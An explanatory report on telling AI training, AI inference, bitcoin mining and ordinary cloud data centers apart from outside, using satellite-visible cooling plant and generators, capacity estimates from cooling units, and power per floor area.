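# Telling AI training, AI inference and crypto mining apart from outside the facility

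## What is an outside observer trying to tell apart?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest use hundreds of megawatts, and developers are planning sites of a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Some data centers train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Others run trained models for users, mine bitcoin, or host ordinary software for banks, online shops and research laboratories. Owners seldom disclose which of these a site does, or in what proportion. Some companies have also turned bitcoin mines into AI sites, so people outside have to infer a site's current use from what they can observe.

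Outside observers have different reasons for telling these uses apart. Grid planners have to decide which power plants and lines to build, and how a data center will behave on the network depends on the work it does. Matevosyan and Mai (2026), in *Grid Integration of Large Loads*, attribute about 55 percent of the forecast growth in US peak demand to data centers. People who forecast AI progress watch construction because it limits the size of future models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, if current trends hold, the largest training run two years after its publication could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Governments may also one day agree to limit training, and one of the test cases in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is verifying that known computers are not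 carrying out a large training run.

### The four uses

Training is the computing that adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A large run uses thousands of accelerators at once. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In each step, every chip processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. Then all the chips exchange results, apply the combined change and start again. Every step waits for the slowest chip (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). The chips draw more power while they compute than while they communicate. The resulting cycle in power, which repeats about once a second, is the training rhythm.

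This waiting makes the network between chips nearly as important as the chips themselves. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site near Atlanta where one flat network can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company built the halls on two floors to shorten the cables. Each rack (a cabinet of computers) holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts (kW). Air cooling cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid flows through cold plates on the chips.

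Reliable power matters less for AI training than the price of the machines might suggest. Operators save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, at intervals. After a power failure they resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. *Large Loads*, a guide for grid engineers (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), reports that training centers typically skip backup batteries for their computers because the batteries would cost more than the lost work. Microsoft picked a site with a dependable grid connection for its Atlanta GPUs and left out both batteries and on-site generators for them.

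Inference means running a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed, to answer requests or to produce text, images or data. It can use the same accelerators as training, but a request usually occupies one server or one rack, so the links between distant racks matter much less. Scher and Thiergart imagine a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. They judge that it could still serve text efficiently but could not efficiently take part in a training run spread over many such groups. When someone is waiting for the output, the site needs short delays (low latency) and few outages, which usually means backup power. Work that nobody is waiting for, such as generating synthetic data overnight, doesn't have these requirements. Because requests come and go at every step of the serving software, the chips' power use fluctuates without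 a regular rhythm.

Bitcoin miners compete by guessing numbers. A mining machine combines a proposed batch of transactions with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed formula called a hash function, and checks whether the output falls below a target. It repeats this trillions of times a second, using a chip that does only this hashing and is useless for AI. The machines don't need each other's results, so a mine can manage with a modest internet connection and cheap internal wiring. Meier and colleagues describe mining as turning energy into money, on margins so thin that most miners buy neither batteries nor generators. Miners also curtail, which means deliberately cutting their electricity use in response to a price, a payment or an order. For example, they switch off when power costs more than the coins it would earn.

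Ordinary cloud computing is the most conventional of the four workloads. A Microsoft executive quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described the traditional data center as running "millions of separate applications for multiple customers." Most of that work runs on general-purpose processors (CPUs) in racks that draw 7 to 10 kW, compared with 30 to more than 100 kW for AI racks, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*. Standard networks and air cooling are enough. Customer contracts promise near-constant availability, so backup batteries and generators are standard.

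Scientific computing resembles AI training more than web hosting, both in its hardware and in how it is run. A climate or physics simulation may run on thousands of processors, often GPUs, that exchange results at every step, and its operators save checkpoints as AI developers do. Meier and colleagues group national laboratories with AI training centers when they explain which facilities go without backup batteries.

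A single facility may also house cloud computing, AI training and storage in different parts, as Matevosyan and Mai point out. Where many tenants rent space, the building's owner does not control what they compute.

### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, but the chips run on less than one volt. A chain of equipment between them lowers the voltage in steps and converts alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC). The voltages below are for a conventional data center and come from Chen and colleagues and from Meier and colleagues. The losses come from *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026).

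| Stage | What it does | Voltage afterwards | Share of power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid substation | Takes power from the transmission line (115–230 kV for sites above 100 MW) and lowers the voltage | 11–15 kV | 2–3%, together with the next stage |
| Building transformer | Lowers it again for distribution to the halls | 400–480 V | see above |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Converts AC to DC and back, with batteries attached to the DC side | 400–480 V | 2–4% |
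| Rack power supply | Converts AC to DC for the computers | about 54 V | 4–6% |
| Regulators beside the chip | Lower the voltage for the processor itself | under 1 V | 8–12% |

Multiplying the midpoints of those ranges gives an overall efficiency of about 81 percent, not counting power used for cooling. Designers are now moving to 400 or 800 volts of DC inside the building, which removes some of the conversions.

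The UPS powers a site between a grid failure and the moment its generators take over. Meier and colleagues list typical running times of one to two minutes at the largest company-run sites, five minutes at cloud sites and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes where the customers are financial firms. A data center may also switch to its batteries when a fault on a nearby line makes the voltage sag for a fraction of a second, and the grid operator then sees the site's demand vanish. Ride-through is the ability to stay connected during such a dip.

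A crypto mine has a shorter power chain. In the layout that Meier and colleagues show, transformers lower the supply to 34.5 kV and then to 416/240 V, which feeds each machine's power supply with no UPS or generator in between.

Several quantities in later arguments depend on where along this chain they are measured. The IT load is the power drawn by the computers, without cooling and other overhead. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by the computers over the same period. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and a Google average of 1.09, and some miners told them they had reached 1.04. Rack density is the power drawn by one cabinet, in kilowatts. A site that draws 100 MW with a PUE of 1.2 has an IT load of about 83 MW, enough for some 600 racks of the kind Microsoft installed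 in Atlanta, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 ordinary cloud racks.

A facility meter measures power on the supply to a whole site or building, upstream of every stage in the table except perhaps the substation. Its readings over time make up the site's load profile. It records the combined power of every rack, pump and fan behind it, and the equipment in between smooths abrupt changes. A GPU's power can jump within microseconds, but according to Meier and colleagues the rack power supply stretches the jump to as much as 50 milliseconds. That is still short compared with a training rhythm of about a second.

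### Who is looking, and with what access

The public can study AI data centers through images, maps and documents. The research group Epoch AI keeps the best-known open database of these sites, which it defines by their specialized hardware. That definition does not separate training from inference, because the same site may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its staff find sites through news reports and satellite pictures, look for cooling units, generators and substations, and check them against building and air-quality permits and company statements. They estimate that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Even when they have measured a site well, they may not know who uses it, since AI companies often keep their rental deals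 secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that has long studied satellite images of nuclear sites, describes a similar limit in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can follow construction and make broad estimates of capacity, but they cannot see the chips indoors.

A grid operator (here, the utility or the company that runs the transmission network) has meters where the site connects. It may also have fault recorders, which capture voltage and current in fine detail when something goes wrong on the lines. It can also ask the developer what the site will run. In a 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, says planners should find out whether a site will do traditional computing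 and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages for mixed sites. NERC also says transmission owners should install recorders or get access to existing ones. But the alert carries no penalties, and Matevosyan and Mai report that developers often treat their demand profiles as trade secrets and that utilities frequently receive incomplete or late information. Most of what a grid operator does learn stays confidential.

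The inspector, someone whom a law or treaty entitles to install a sensor on site, exists for now mostly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed schemes for international AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption. Kimpson and colleagues prefer a meter that the inspector clamps onto an input cable and secures over the counters built into the chips, because the operator controls that hardware and could tamper with the counters. A realistic meter would sit at the rack or at the facility's supply and take around ten readings a second. Any test applied to those readings will sometimes flag an honest operator, and the share of innocent cases it flags is its false-alarm rate.

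### Three questions of rising difficulty

"What is this site for?" is really several questions, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

Whether a facility contains accelerators is a question about its equipment. Finding them rules out a pure bitcoin mine and most ordinary cloud halls. Operators cannot quickly replace accelerators along with the heavy power and cooling equipment they require, so the answer tends to stay correct for a while. The size of the electricity supply does not settle the question, because a bitcoin mine and an AI site can both draw 100 MW.

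An observer must determine whether the accelerators are running AI. GPUs can also simulate weather and molecules, render film, or sit idle while their owner waits for a customer. To tell the difference, the observer needs some information about the software, which a photograph of the roof is unlikely to show.

AI training and inference may use identical buildings, chips and cooling, and differ only in the schedule of the work. Microsoft says its Atlanta design suits training, but that it built the site for other AI work too, from fine-tuning to generating synthetic data. Some of those jobs mix training with inference. An observer's answer may therefore stay correct for a week or only an afternoon. Under an agreement that limited training, an operator would have the most reason to mislead an inspector about this distinction, and would also control the schedule.

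## How does a bitcoin mine look different from an AI data center?

A bitcoin mine and an AI data center that draw the same power give off nearly the same amount of heat, but they differ in how they remove it and in what happens when the grid fails. Much of the equipment for cooling and backup power is outdoors and visible in satellite images.

Bitcoin mines look different from AI data centers mostly for financial reasons. Mining companies generally treat their machines as disposable, and electricity accounts for almost all of a mine's operating cost, according to Smolaks (2025), *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*. A miner that loses power for an hour loses that hour's coins but also saves the cost of the electricity. An AI operator has far more capital sitting idle during an outage. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, of which $26 billion goes on servers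 and networking. If that equipment has to recoup its cost in five years, each idle hour wastes about $600 per megawatt, not counting the effect on customers.

### Sheds, containers and sealed halls

A mining machine needs a power cable, moving air and some kind of roof. Smolaks reports that many mines don't use standard server racks, and that some operators keep machines outdoors with little more than shelter from the rain. Data Center Dynamics' *The crypto pivot to AI* reports that Crusoe, a developer that now builds AI campuses, started in 2018 by placing containers of mining computers at oil wells, where they ran on gas that would otherwise have been burned off.

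Air carries heat poorly, so an air-cooled mine has to move a lot of air. Removing 1 MW takes about 55 cubic meters per second if the air warms by 15°C as it passes the machines. These mines are typically long, narrow sheds or containers with air intakes on one side and large fans on the other. Open ground between the rows keeps machines from taking in hot exhaust from the next row.

Water that warms by 15°C can carry away a megawatt of heat at a flow of about 16 liters a second, so pipes can replace most of the airflow around an AI hall's dense racks. The walls stay closed to keep out dust and weather, and cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building releases the heat.

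That machinery and the related equipment indoors take up a lot of room. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York State, TeraWulf first mined bitcoin and now also leases out AI halls. Fay (2026), in *GPUs And RAM Are In Short Supply*, describes a 200 MW AI building there whose four data halls occupy only 132,000 of its 330,000 square feet. TeraWulf poured concrete slab floors because liquid-cooled racks can weigh 8,000 pounds, too much for the raised floors of older data centers.

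The shell of the building is limited evidence, because AI halls and warehouses both tend to have large, flat, pale roofs. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) advises analysts to check what surrounds the building. If a building of that size has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.

### The cooling plant from above

FAS recommends images at 50 centimeters per pixel or better for recognizing the equipment around a hall. Guidance from FAS and Epoch AI covers most of the items below, but not the fan wall of an air-cooled mine, which faces sideways and may not be visible in an overhead image. Aerial photographs taken at an angle, or pictures from the road, show it better.

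| Equipment | What it does | What an image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fan wall | Drives outdoor air straight past the machines | Fans or louvers along the side of a shed |
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the cooling liquid and blows the heat into the air | A box with a grid of small fans, distinct only in images finer than about 30 cm per pixel |
| Dry cooler | Blows air over coils of warm liquid, without refrigeration | A box with fans, easy to confuse with a chiller |
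| Cooling tower | Evaporates water to remove heat | Rectangular clusters with large circular fan openings |
| Backup generator | Supplies power after a grid failure, usually by burning diesel | Thin rectangles without fans, in regular rows along the hall |
| Gas turbine | Supplies main power on site | Larger units with round exhaust stacks |

Chillers are the most useful item on this list for telling a mine from an AI data center, since a miner whose machines run well in hot air has no reason to pay for refrigeration. Their absence is weaker evidence, because operators often put water-cooled chillers indoors and some AI halls use only dry coolers.

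Heat alone does not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center. SatVu (2025), a British company that operates thermal-imaging satellites, published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which the cooling systems and substations stand out. Riot Platforms has a mine in the town that draws 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An AI data center drawing that much power would give off as much heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly, but a mine running around the clock would do the same.

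Thermal images are more useful for showing whether a site is running, and which part of it, though ordinary photographs are sometimes enough. At a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, analysts judged one building operational partly from colored smears on its cooling tower fans, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A satellite records different colors a moment apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each.

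### Backup generators

Most miners save a lot of money by not buying backup power equipment. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025) attributes about 45 percent of data centers' spending on power equipment to backup. A miner without backup loses only the coins it would have mined during occasional outages.

When a company builds AI halls on a mining site, it usually adds generators. IREN, which started in crypto mining, has a 50 MW AI building on its 750 MW campus at Childress, Texas. The building has UPS systems, diesel generators and dedicated heat-rejection equipment, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *IREN Horizon 1*. The change can be visible long before the computers arrive. At Helios, a former mine in Afton, Texas, images from August 2025 showed generator pads and steel frames for chillers, three months after land clearing began and about a year before the first AI building's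 opening date in Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*.

US sites normally need an air-quality permit for diesel engines, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a developer plans and how powerful each one is.

A long row of generators is therefore good evidence against a plain bitcoin mine, but a lack of generators is much weaker evidence for one. Microsoft's site near Atlanta has no generators for its GPUs, yet Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the campus at 636 MW of IT load. Epoch AI also warns that backup capacity falls well below peak demand at a growing number of the largest AI sites. The main power source may also be outside the image. The Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with roughly 770,000 GPUs, draws on a dedicated gas plant 1.5 kilometers away in Mississippi, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*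 (2026).

Even trained observers can disagree about what a row of boxes contains. Fay, who toured Lake Mariner, reported in May 2026 that the site had no diesel generators. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes a row of backup generators still being installed along the east side of one AI building that July. The generators may have arrived after Fay's visit. Or the boxes may hold something else, such as the UPS equipment that TeraWulf has suppliers partly assemble off site, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's Lake Mariner Campus*. FAS acknowledges that backup generators look like pale containers with no strong visual markings, and analysts recognize them mainly by their arrangement.

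### Fences, roads and building time

Fences and heavy-duty roads are weak evidence of which building holds what, because almost any industrial site has them and, at Lake Mariner, the mine and the AI halls share a campus. TeraWulf does advertise "enterprise-grade" physical protection to its AI tenants in *WULF Compute*, which makes sense for a landlord housing another company's chips. Parked cars are evidence only that staff are probably present.

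Construction time may not be a better clue. A mine has much less equipment to install, but at Lake Mariner the first mining capacity took longer to build than the AI building was expected to take. Fay reports that TeraWulf took 18 months to get its first 50 MW of mining ready. Its 200 MW AI building broke ground in January 2026, and the company planned to switch on the power toward the end of that summer. Epoch AI estimated the end of October, which would still be only about ten months. However, the AI project started on a site that was already running, and it had a large workforce. Techzine's *Scaling at speed* (2026) reports about 1,600 people working day and night on the campus.

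AI sites elsewhere take longer. FAS gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning, and Epoch AI found that the largest sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Both ranges include the mine's 18 months, so construction speed is weak evidence of a building's purpose. Images taken during construction are more useful for showing the interior. FAS notes that before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

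### Estimating capacity from cooling units

A site has to get rid of nearly all the power it uses as heat, so the size of its cooling plant limits the size of its electrical load. Epoch AI's method has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment in a high-resolution image.
2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans.
3. Estimate the capacity of each unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products.
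4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT load.

The power of the whole site is the IT load times the peak PUE, which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

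One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. That gives an independent estimate of 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1 percent of the estimate from the image.

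Cooling capacity should lie between the IT load and the total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the towers could serve an IT load of roughly 175 to 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW for the entire campus, or about 79 MW per building, so the towers on this building could apparently handle more than twice that building's share. Owners may install spare towers, leave room for later equipment, or cool ordinary servers that an AI database doesn't count. A cooling count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the load, which can be much lower.

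Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of it. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT load estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true load, which for a 100 MW estimate means about 71 to 140 MW. The model is probably slightly less accurate than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data and had the true cooling capacity for only two sites.

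Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors than miscounting it. Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for its size, because the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan than cooling towers do. FAS reports that the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which uses both towers and chillers and has a published capacity of 300 MW. Other records can narrow such a range. Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 MW for each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and settled on 147 MW.

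This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the computers are doing. To convert megawatts into numbers of AI chips, Epoch AI's staff use records of which company owns which chips. If they mistook a liquid-cooled mine for an AI site, they would still get a plausible number of GPUs.

### Where the clues fail

Liquid-cooled mines are the most likely to be mistaken for AI data centers. Some miners submerge their machines in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, and others pump liquid through plates on the chips. Both designs replace the fan wall with dry coolers or cooling towers that resemble those at an AI data center. Mission Critical's *The digital infrastructure monstrosity* describes crypto facilities that use direct liquid cooling but, as is usual for mines, have no generators or UPS. At these sites, the lack of generators is a better clue than the cooling equipment.

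Microsoft's Atlanta site has no generators, so an observer has to identify it by its cooling plant. Microsoft says the heat from its GPUs leaves through "one of the largest chiller plants on the planet", which no miner would buy. A closed building with dry coolers and no generators would be ambiguous, and one may exist. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists dry coolers for that campus's AI halls, and if Fay is right about the generators, an observer can't distinguish those halls from a liquid-cooled mine by images alone. The campus had 245 MW of bitcoin mining and 22.5 MW of AI and scientific computing in September 2025, which outsiders know because TeraWulf published the figures.

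The type of building doesn't reliably distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center. Meta houses part of its Prometheus project in New Albany, Ohio, in weatherproof tents, according to an Epoch AI note quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Operators can also put accelerators in shipping containers. A container with chillers and a generator beside it is more likely to hold accelerators than one with fans in its side wall. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific converted bitcoin-mining buildings into AI halls, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

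### AI or ordinary cloud, training or inference

Generators, chillers and substations are also standard at ordinary cloud data centers. Epoch AI uses the combination to tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The amount of cooling is the best remaining clue. At Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, workers began clearing land for three zones on the same day in October 2023. Two later received enough cooling for Epoch AI to classify them as AI, and the third did not.

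An AI data center may have no obvious fans outside. Amazon's standard cloud buildings have none, yet Epoch AI says that one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the distinction with a decision-tree model trained on public disclosures about power capacity, rack density, cooling, PUE and size. Few sites have public confirmation that they run AI, and a site without it may still run AI, so the training data contained confirmed AI sites and unknowns but no confirmed non-AI sites. The study used the model only as a screen to supplement other evidence. A photograph doesn't show rack density or PUE, two of the model's inputs.

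No outdoor feature shows whether an AI data center is used for training or inference. The two-story design of Microsoft's Atlanta hall comes closest, because it shortens the cables, which matters most for large training runs. A site without backup generators could be used for either. Training tolerates outages well, and Microsoft expects its grid connection alone to provide 99.99 percent availability, or less than an hour of downtime a year, which is enough for many inference customers. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf hands over finished halls and its tenants decide what to install and run.

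## How much does power per floor area reveal about the hardware inside?

AI buildings and ordinary data centers differ much less in power per floor area than their racks differ in power. An ordinary rack of servers draws less than 10 kW, while a current AI rack draws well over 100. In the comparison below, the building that uses the most power per floor area is a bitcoin mine.

### Which power, and which floor?

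The measure is IT load divided by floor area, given here in watts per square foot because US developers publish areas in square feet (100 W per square foot is about 1.1 kW per square meter). Both the load and the area are easy to get wrong.

Crusoe is building an AI campus in Abilene, Texas. A state construction record, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), lists Building 3 as a single story of 484,960 square feet. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW per building, including cooling, or 303 W per square foot. If the peak PUE is 1.4, the IT load is about 105 MW, or 217 W per square foot.

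Using the wrong area can cause a larger error. Crusoe planned eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor and 1.2 GW of power (Crusoe, 2025), or 300 W per square foot including overhead. The land covers 875 acres, according to Epoch AI, and dividing by that area instead gives 31 W per square foot. The result also depends on whether the floor area is that of the whole building or only the rooms that hold computers. At TeraWulf's 200 MW AI building at Lake Mariner, the data halls take up 40 percent of the floor. If the 200 MW is all IT load, the density is about 600 W per square foot of building and 1,500 W per square foot of data hall.

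An overhead image shows the roof but not the number of floors under it. STACK Infrastructure, which rents out data centers, announced a campus of two two-story buildings in Loudoun County, Virginia. DC Byte's *Loudoun County Campus* lists the campus at 1.31 million square feet and 144 MW, or 110 W per square foot of floor. An analyst who measured only the roofs would get 220 W per square foot, almost exactly the figure for Crusoe's AI building.

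The European Commission requires data centers with an installed IT power demand of 500 kW or more to report to a European database. The rules define that demand as the total for the network equipment, servers and storage installed in the computer room, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Operators who can't determine it may report the rated figure instead if they indicate which one they used. American press releases follow no such convention, and "capacity" may mean either the IT load or the whole power supply.

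### From the rack to the building

Surveys disagree about typical rack density. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators for the most common rack density on their site. The usual answer was still 4 to 5 kW, but the answers averaged 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a small number of very dense facilities. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports an average of 27 kW from another 2026 survey, by the industry association AFCOM. The gap may exist because a few extremely dense racks raise a site's average without changing its most common value.

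Manufacturers' figures for AI racks are easier to compare because Nvidia's design, with 72 GPUs in one rack, has become standard. The version with GB200 chips draws about 120 kW, according to Chen and colleagues. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* allows 142 kW for the next version, with GB300 chips. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack of the newest generation, Vera Rubin.

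Mining machines can be just as dense. Hut 8 installs them in racks of up to 180 kW at Vega, a liquid-cooled mine in Texas (Hut 8, 2025). Shipping containers of mining machines are denser still per square foot. Bitmain's *Specifications Details for ANTSPACE HW5* describes a container 12.2 meters long and 2.4 meters wide, in which 210 water-cooled machines draw just over 1 MW. That is more than 3,000 W per square foot, at least twice the figure for the Lake Mariner data halls. Mining Store's *Bitmain ANTSPACE HD5 V1 Dry Cooling Tower Guide* describes a newer container with the same footprint that holds up to 308 machines and draws 1.5 to 1.7 MW. A yard of containers is less dense than a single container because it also needs access lanes and room for cooling equipment.

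A rack covers only about half a square meter (5 square feet), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but staff need aisles to reach it. If each rack takes up 30 square feet of hall, including its share of the aisles, then 7.8 kW racks draw 260 W per square foot, 120 kW racks draw 4,000 W and Vega's racks draw 6,000 W. An AI hall with 120 kW racks would therefore draw about 15 times as much power per square foot as an ordinary hall.

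The published figures for real sites are much closer together.

| Site | Use | Published power | Likely IT load | Floor area (sq ft) | IT watts per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega, Texas | Bitcoin mine | 205 MW | 193 MW | 162,000 | 1,190 |
| Crusoe Building 3, Abilene, Texas | AI | 147 MW (estimate) | 105 MW | 484,960 | 217 |
| Vantage VA2, Loudoun County, Virginia | Space for rent | 125 MW | 89–125 MW | 749,964 | 119–167 |

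The figures for Vega are the most reliable. Hut 8 reports a PUE of 1.06, which implies an IT load of 193 MW. The site has room for 17,280 machines, each drawing about 11.2 kW at its rated speed and efficiency, which also gives 193 MW. The floor area is less certain. Hut 8 also compares the building to five football fields, which would cover about 288,000 square feet, although the company may have been describing the building's length. Even with the larger area, Vega would have about three times the power per square foot of the Abilene building.

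Crusoe says each building at Abilene can hold up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Epoch AI reads such phrases as a count of GPUs, not of 72-GPU racks, which makes about 700 racks per building. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists a requirement of 1.2 MW for a group of eight racks, or 150 kW per rack, so 700 racks would draw about 105 MW. This agrees with the estimate in the table and with the 100 MW that Crusoe (2026) gives for each of its first two buildings.

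The figures for VA2 come from the project tracker Cleanview. The lower end of the range assumes that the 125 MW includes cooling, at a PUE of 1.4.

The Abilene building has about 700 square feet of floor per AI rack, while Vega has about 150 per rack of mining machines. Supporting equipment accounts for part of the difference. In Vertiv's design, each 142 kW rack comes with a 14 kW rack, which brings the average down to 78 kW per rack. Electrical rooms also take up more of the building. The Uptime Institute notes that the highest-power racks need separate cabinets for their power supplies.

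Redundant power and cooling equipment takes up more floor space. Nvidia advises customers to house these systems in a data center of at least Tier 3, a grade that lets staff service any part of the power and cooling without shutting down the computers. Hut 8 calls Vega a Tier I building, the lowest grade, and puts its cost at about $440,000 per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes roughly $12 million per megawatt for the buildings, land and utility works of an AI site.

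Small AI facilities can have as little power per square foot as ordinary ones. Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters* is a 32,920-square-foot design with racks of up to 73 kW, but it averages 116 W per square foot, about the same as the STACK campus.

### Why dense racks need liquid

Fans can easily cool a 10 kW rack. A 120 kW rack would need 12 times as much air, forced through the narrow gaps between components. About 2 liters of water per second, warming by 15°C, can carry the same heat. Chen and colleagues consider air cooling suitable below about 20 kW per rack, though Schneider Electric sells an air-cooled AI design for 40 kW racks that takes up more floor space than its liquid-cooled versions.

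AI developers could lower their power density by spreading their chips out, and some do. But the links between GPUs are fastest over short distances, and NVIDIA presents liquid cooling partly as a way to place 72 GPUs close enough together to work as one large processor. Miners don't need such links. Hut 8's reasons for liquid cooling its mining machines are a cheaper, denser building and more reliable operation in Texas heat.

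Liquid-cooling pipes in the hall are evidence of hot equipment, but not of any particular chip. Nvidia sells a liquid-cooled rack with up to 256 CPUs, which it describes on its developer site as a system for running large numbers of simulated environments. Landlords may also install the pipes before they know who will move in. Vantage Data Centers plans a campus in Stafford County, Virginia, with liquid cooling that can handle all of the IT load, and the first building won't open until late 2027. STACK offers closed-loop water cooling to both AI and cloud customers.

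Warmer cooling water may also remove one outdoor difference between AI halls and mines, the presence of chillers, which miners would not buy. Nvidia says its newest racks accept water at 45°C, which dry coolers can supply without chillers in most climates.

### What a density figure can rule out

Ordinary cloud buildings have a practical ceiling of about 130 W per square foot, assuming 10 kW racks, 30 square feet per rack and halls that fill 40 percent of the building. Most real buildings are probably well below that. VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the state's association of counties, puts demand at 5 GW across about 340 buildings, an average of 15 MW each. The study, by the Virginia legislature's audit commission (JLARC), gives 250,000 square feet as a typical building size. Together these figures imply about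 60 W per square foot, before subtracting any overhead.

A building at 600 W per square foot is very unlikely to be an ordinary cloud site, as long as the area counts every floor. A building at 200 W per square foot could be almost anything except a plain crypto mine. Crusoe's AI building and Vantage's Stafford County project are both near 200 W per square foot. The Vantage project has 192 MW in 929,000 square feet, according to Blackridge Research's *Vantage Data Centers Announces $2 Billion Investment for New 192MW Campus*.

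If a building draws more than 1,000 W per square foot of total floor area, a mine is currently a better guess than an AI data center. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one mine, the container specifications and two AI sites. Hut 8 also says Vega's design suits AI training, so a later building of the same type could hold GPUs.

High density doesn't prove AI even when mining has been ruled out. Donnellan and colleagues found that 24 percent of operators had at least one rack of 30 kW or more. Asked what drove their densest racks, respondents most often named business software such as databases. Scientific computing and AI training were the most common answers only above 50 kW.

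Power density is even less useful for telling training from inference, because Nvidia sells the same Vera Rubin rack for both, even though developers commonly build AI data centers for one or the other, as Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) write in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. Nvidia also sells racks of a different chip, the Groq 3 LPX, meant to speed up inference. An inspector who found rows of these would have good evidence of inference, but nobody can see them from outside.

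Training and inference differ a little in how much power the chips draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training left about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21 percent. An outsider who doesn't know the cooling overhead could easily miss a gap of that size. Operators can also close the gap by adding more inference servers to the same supply, as the study recommends.

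### Where the figure misleads

Developers fill large buildings in stages. If half the racks in the Abilene building were empty, the utility's meter data would give about 150 W per square foot, cooling included, while a public estimate based on the completed design would still be 303 W per square foot. The metered figure would be accurate for the hardware running at the time but would understate what the building can hold.

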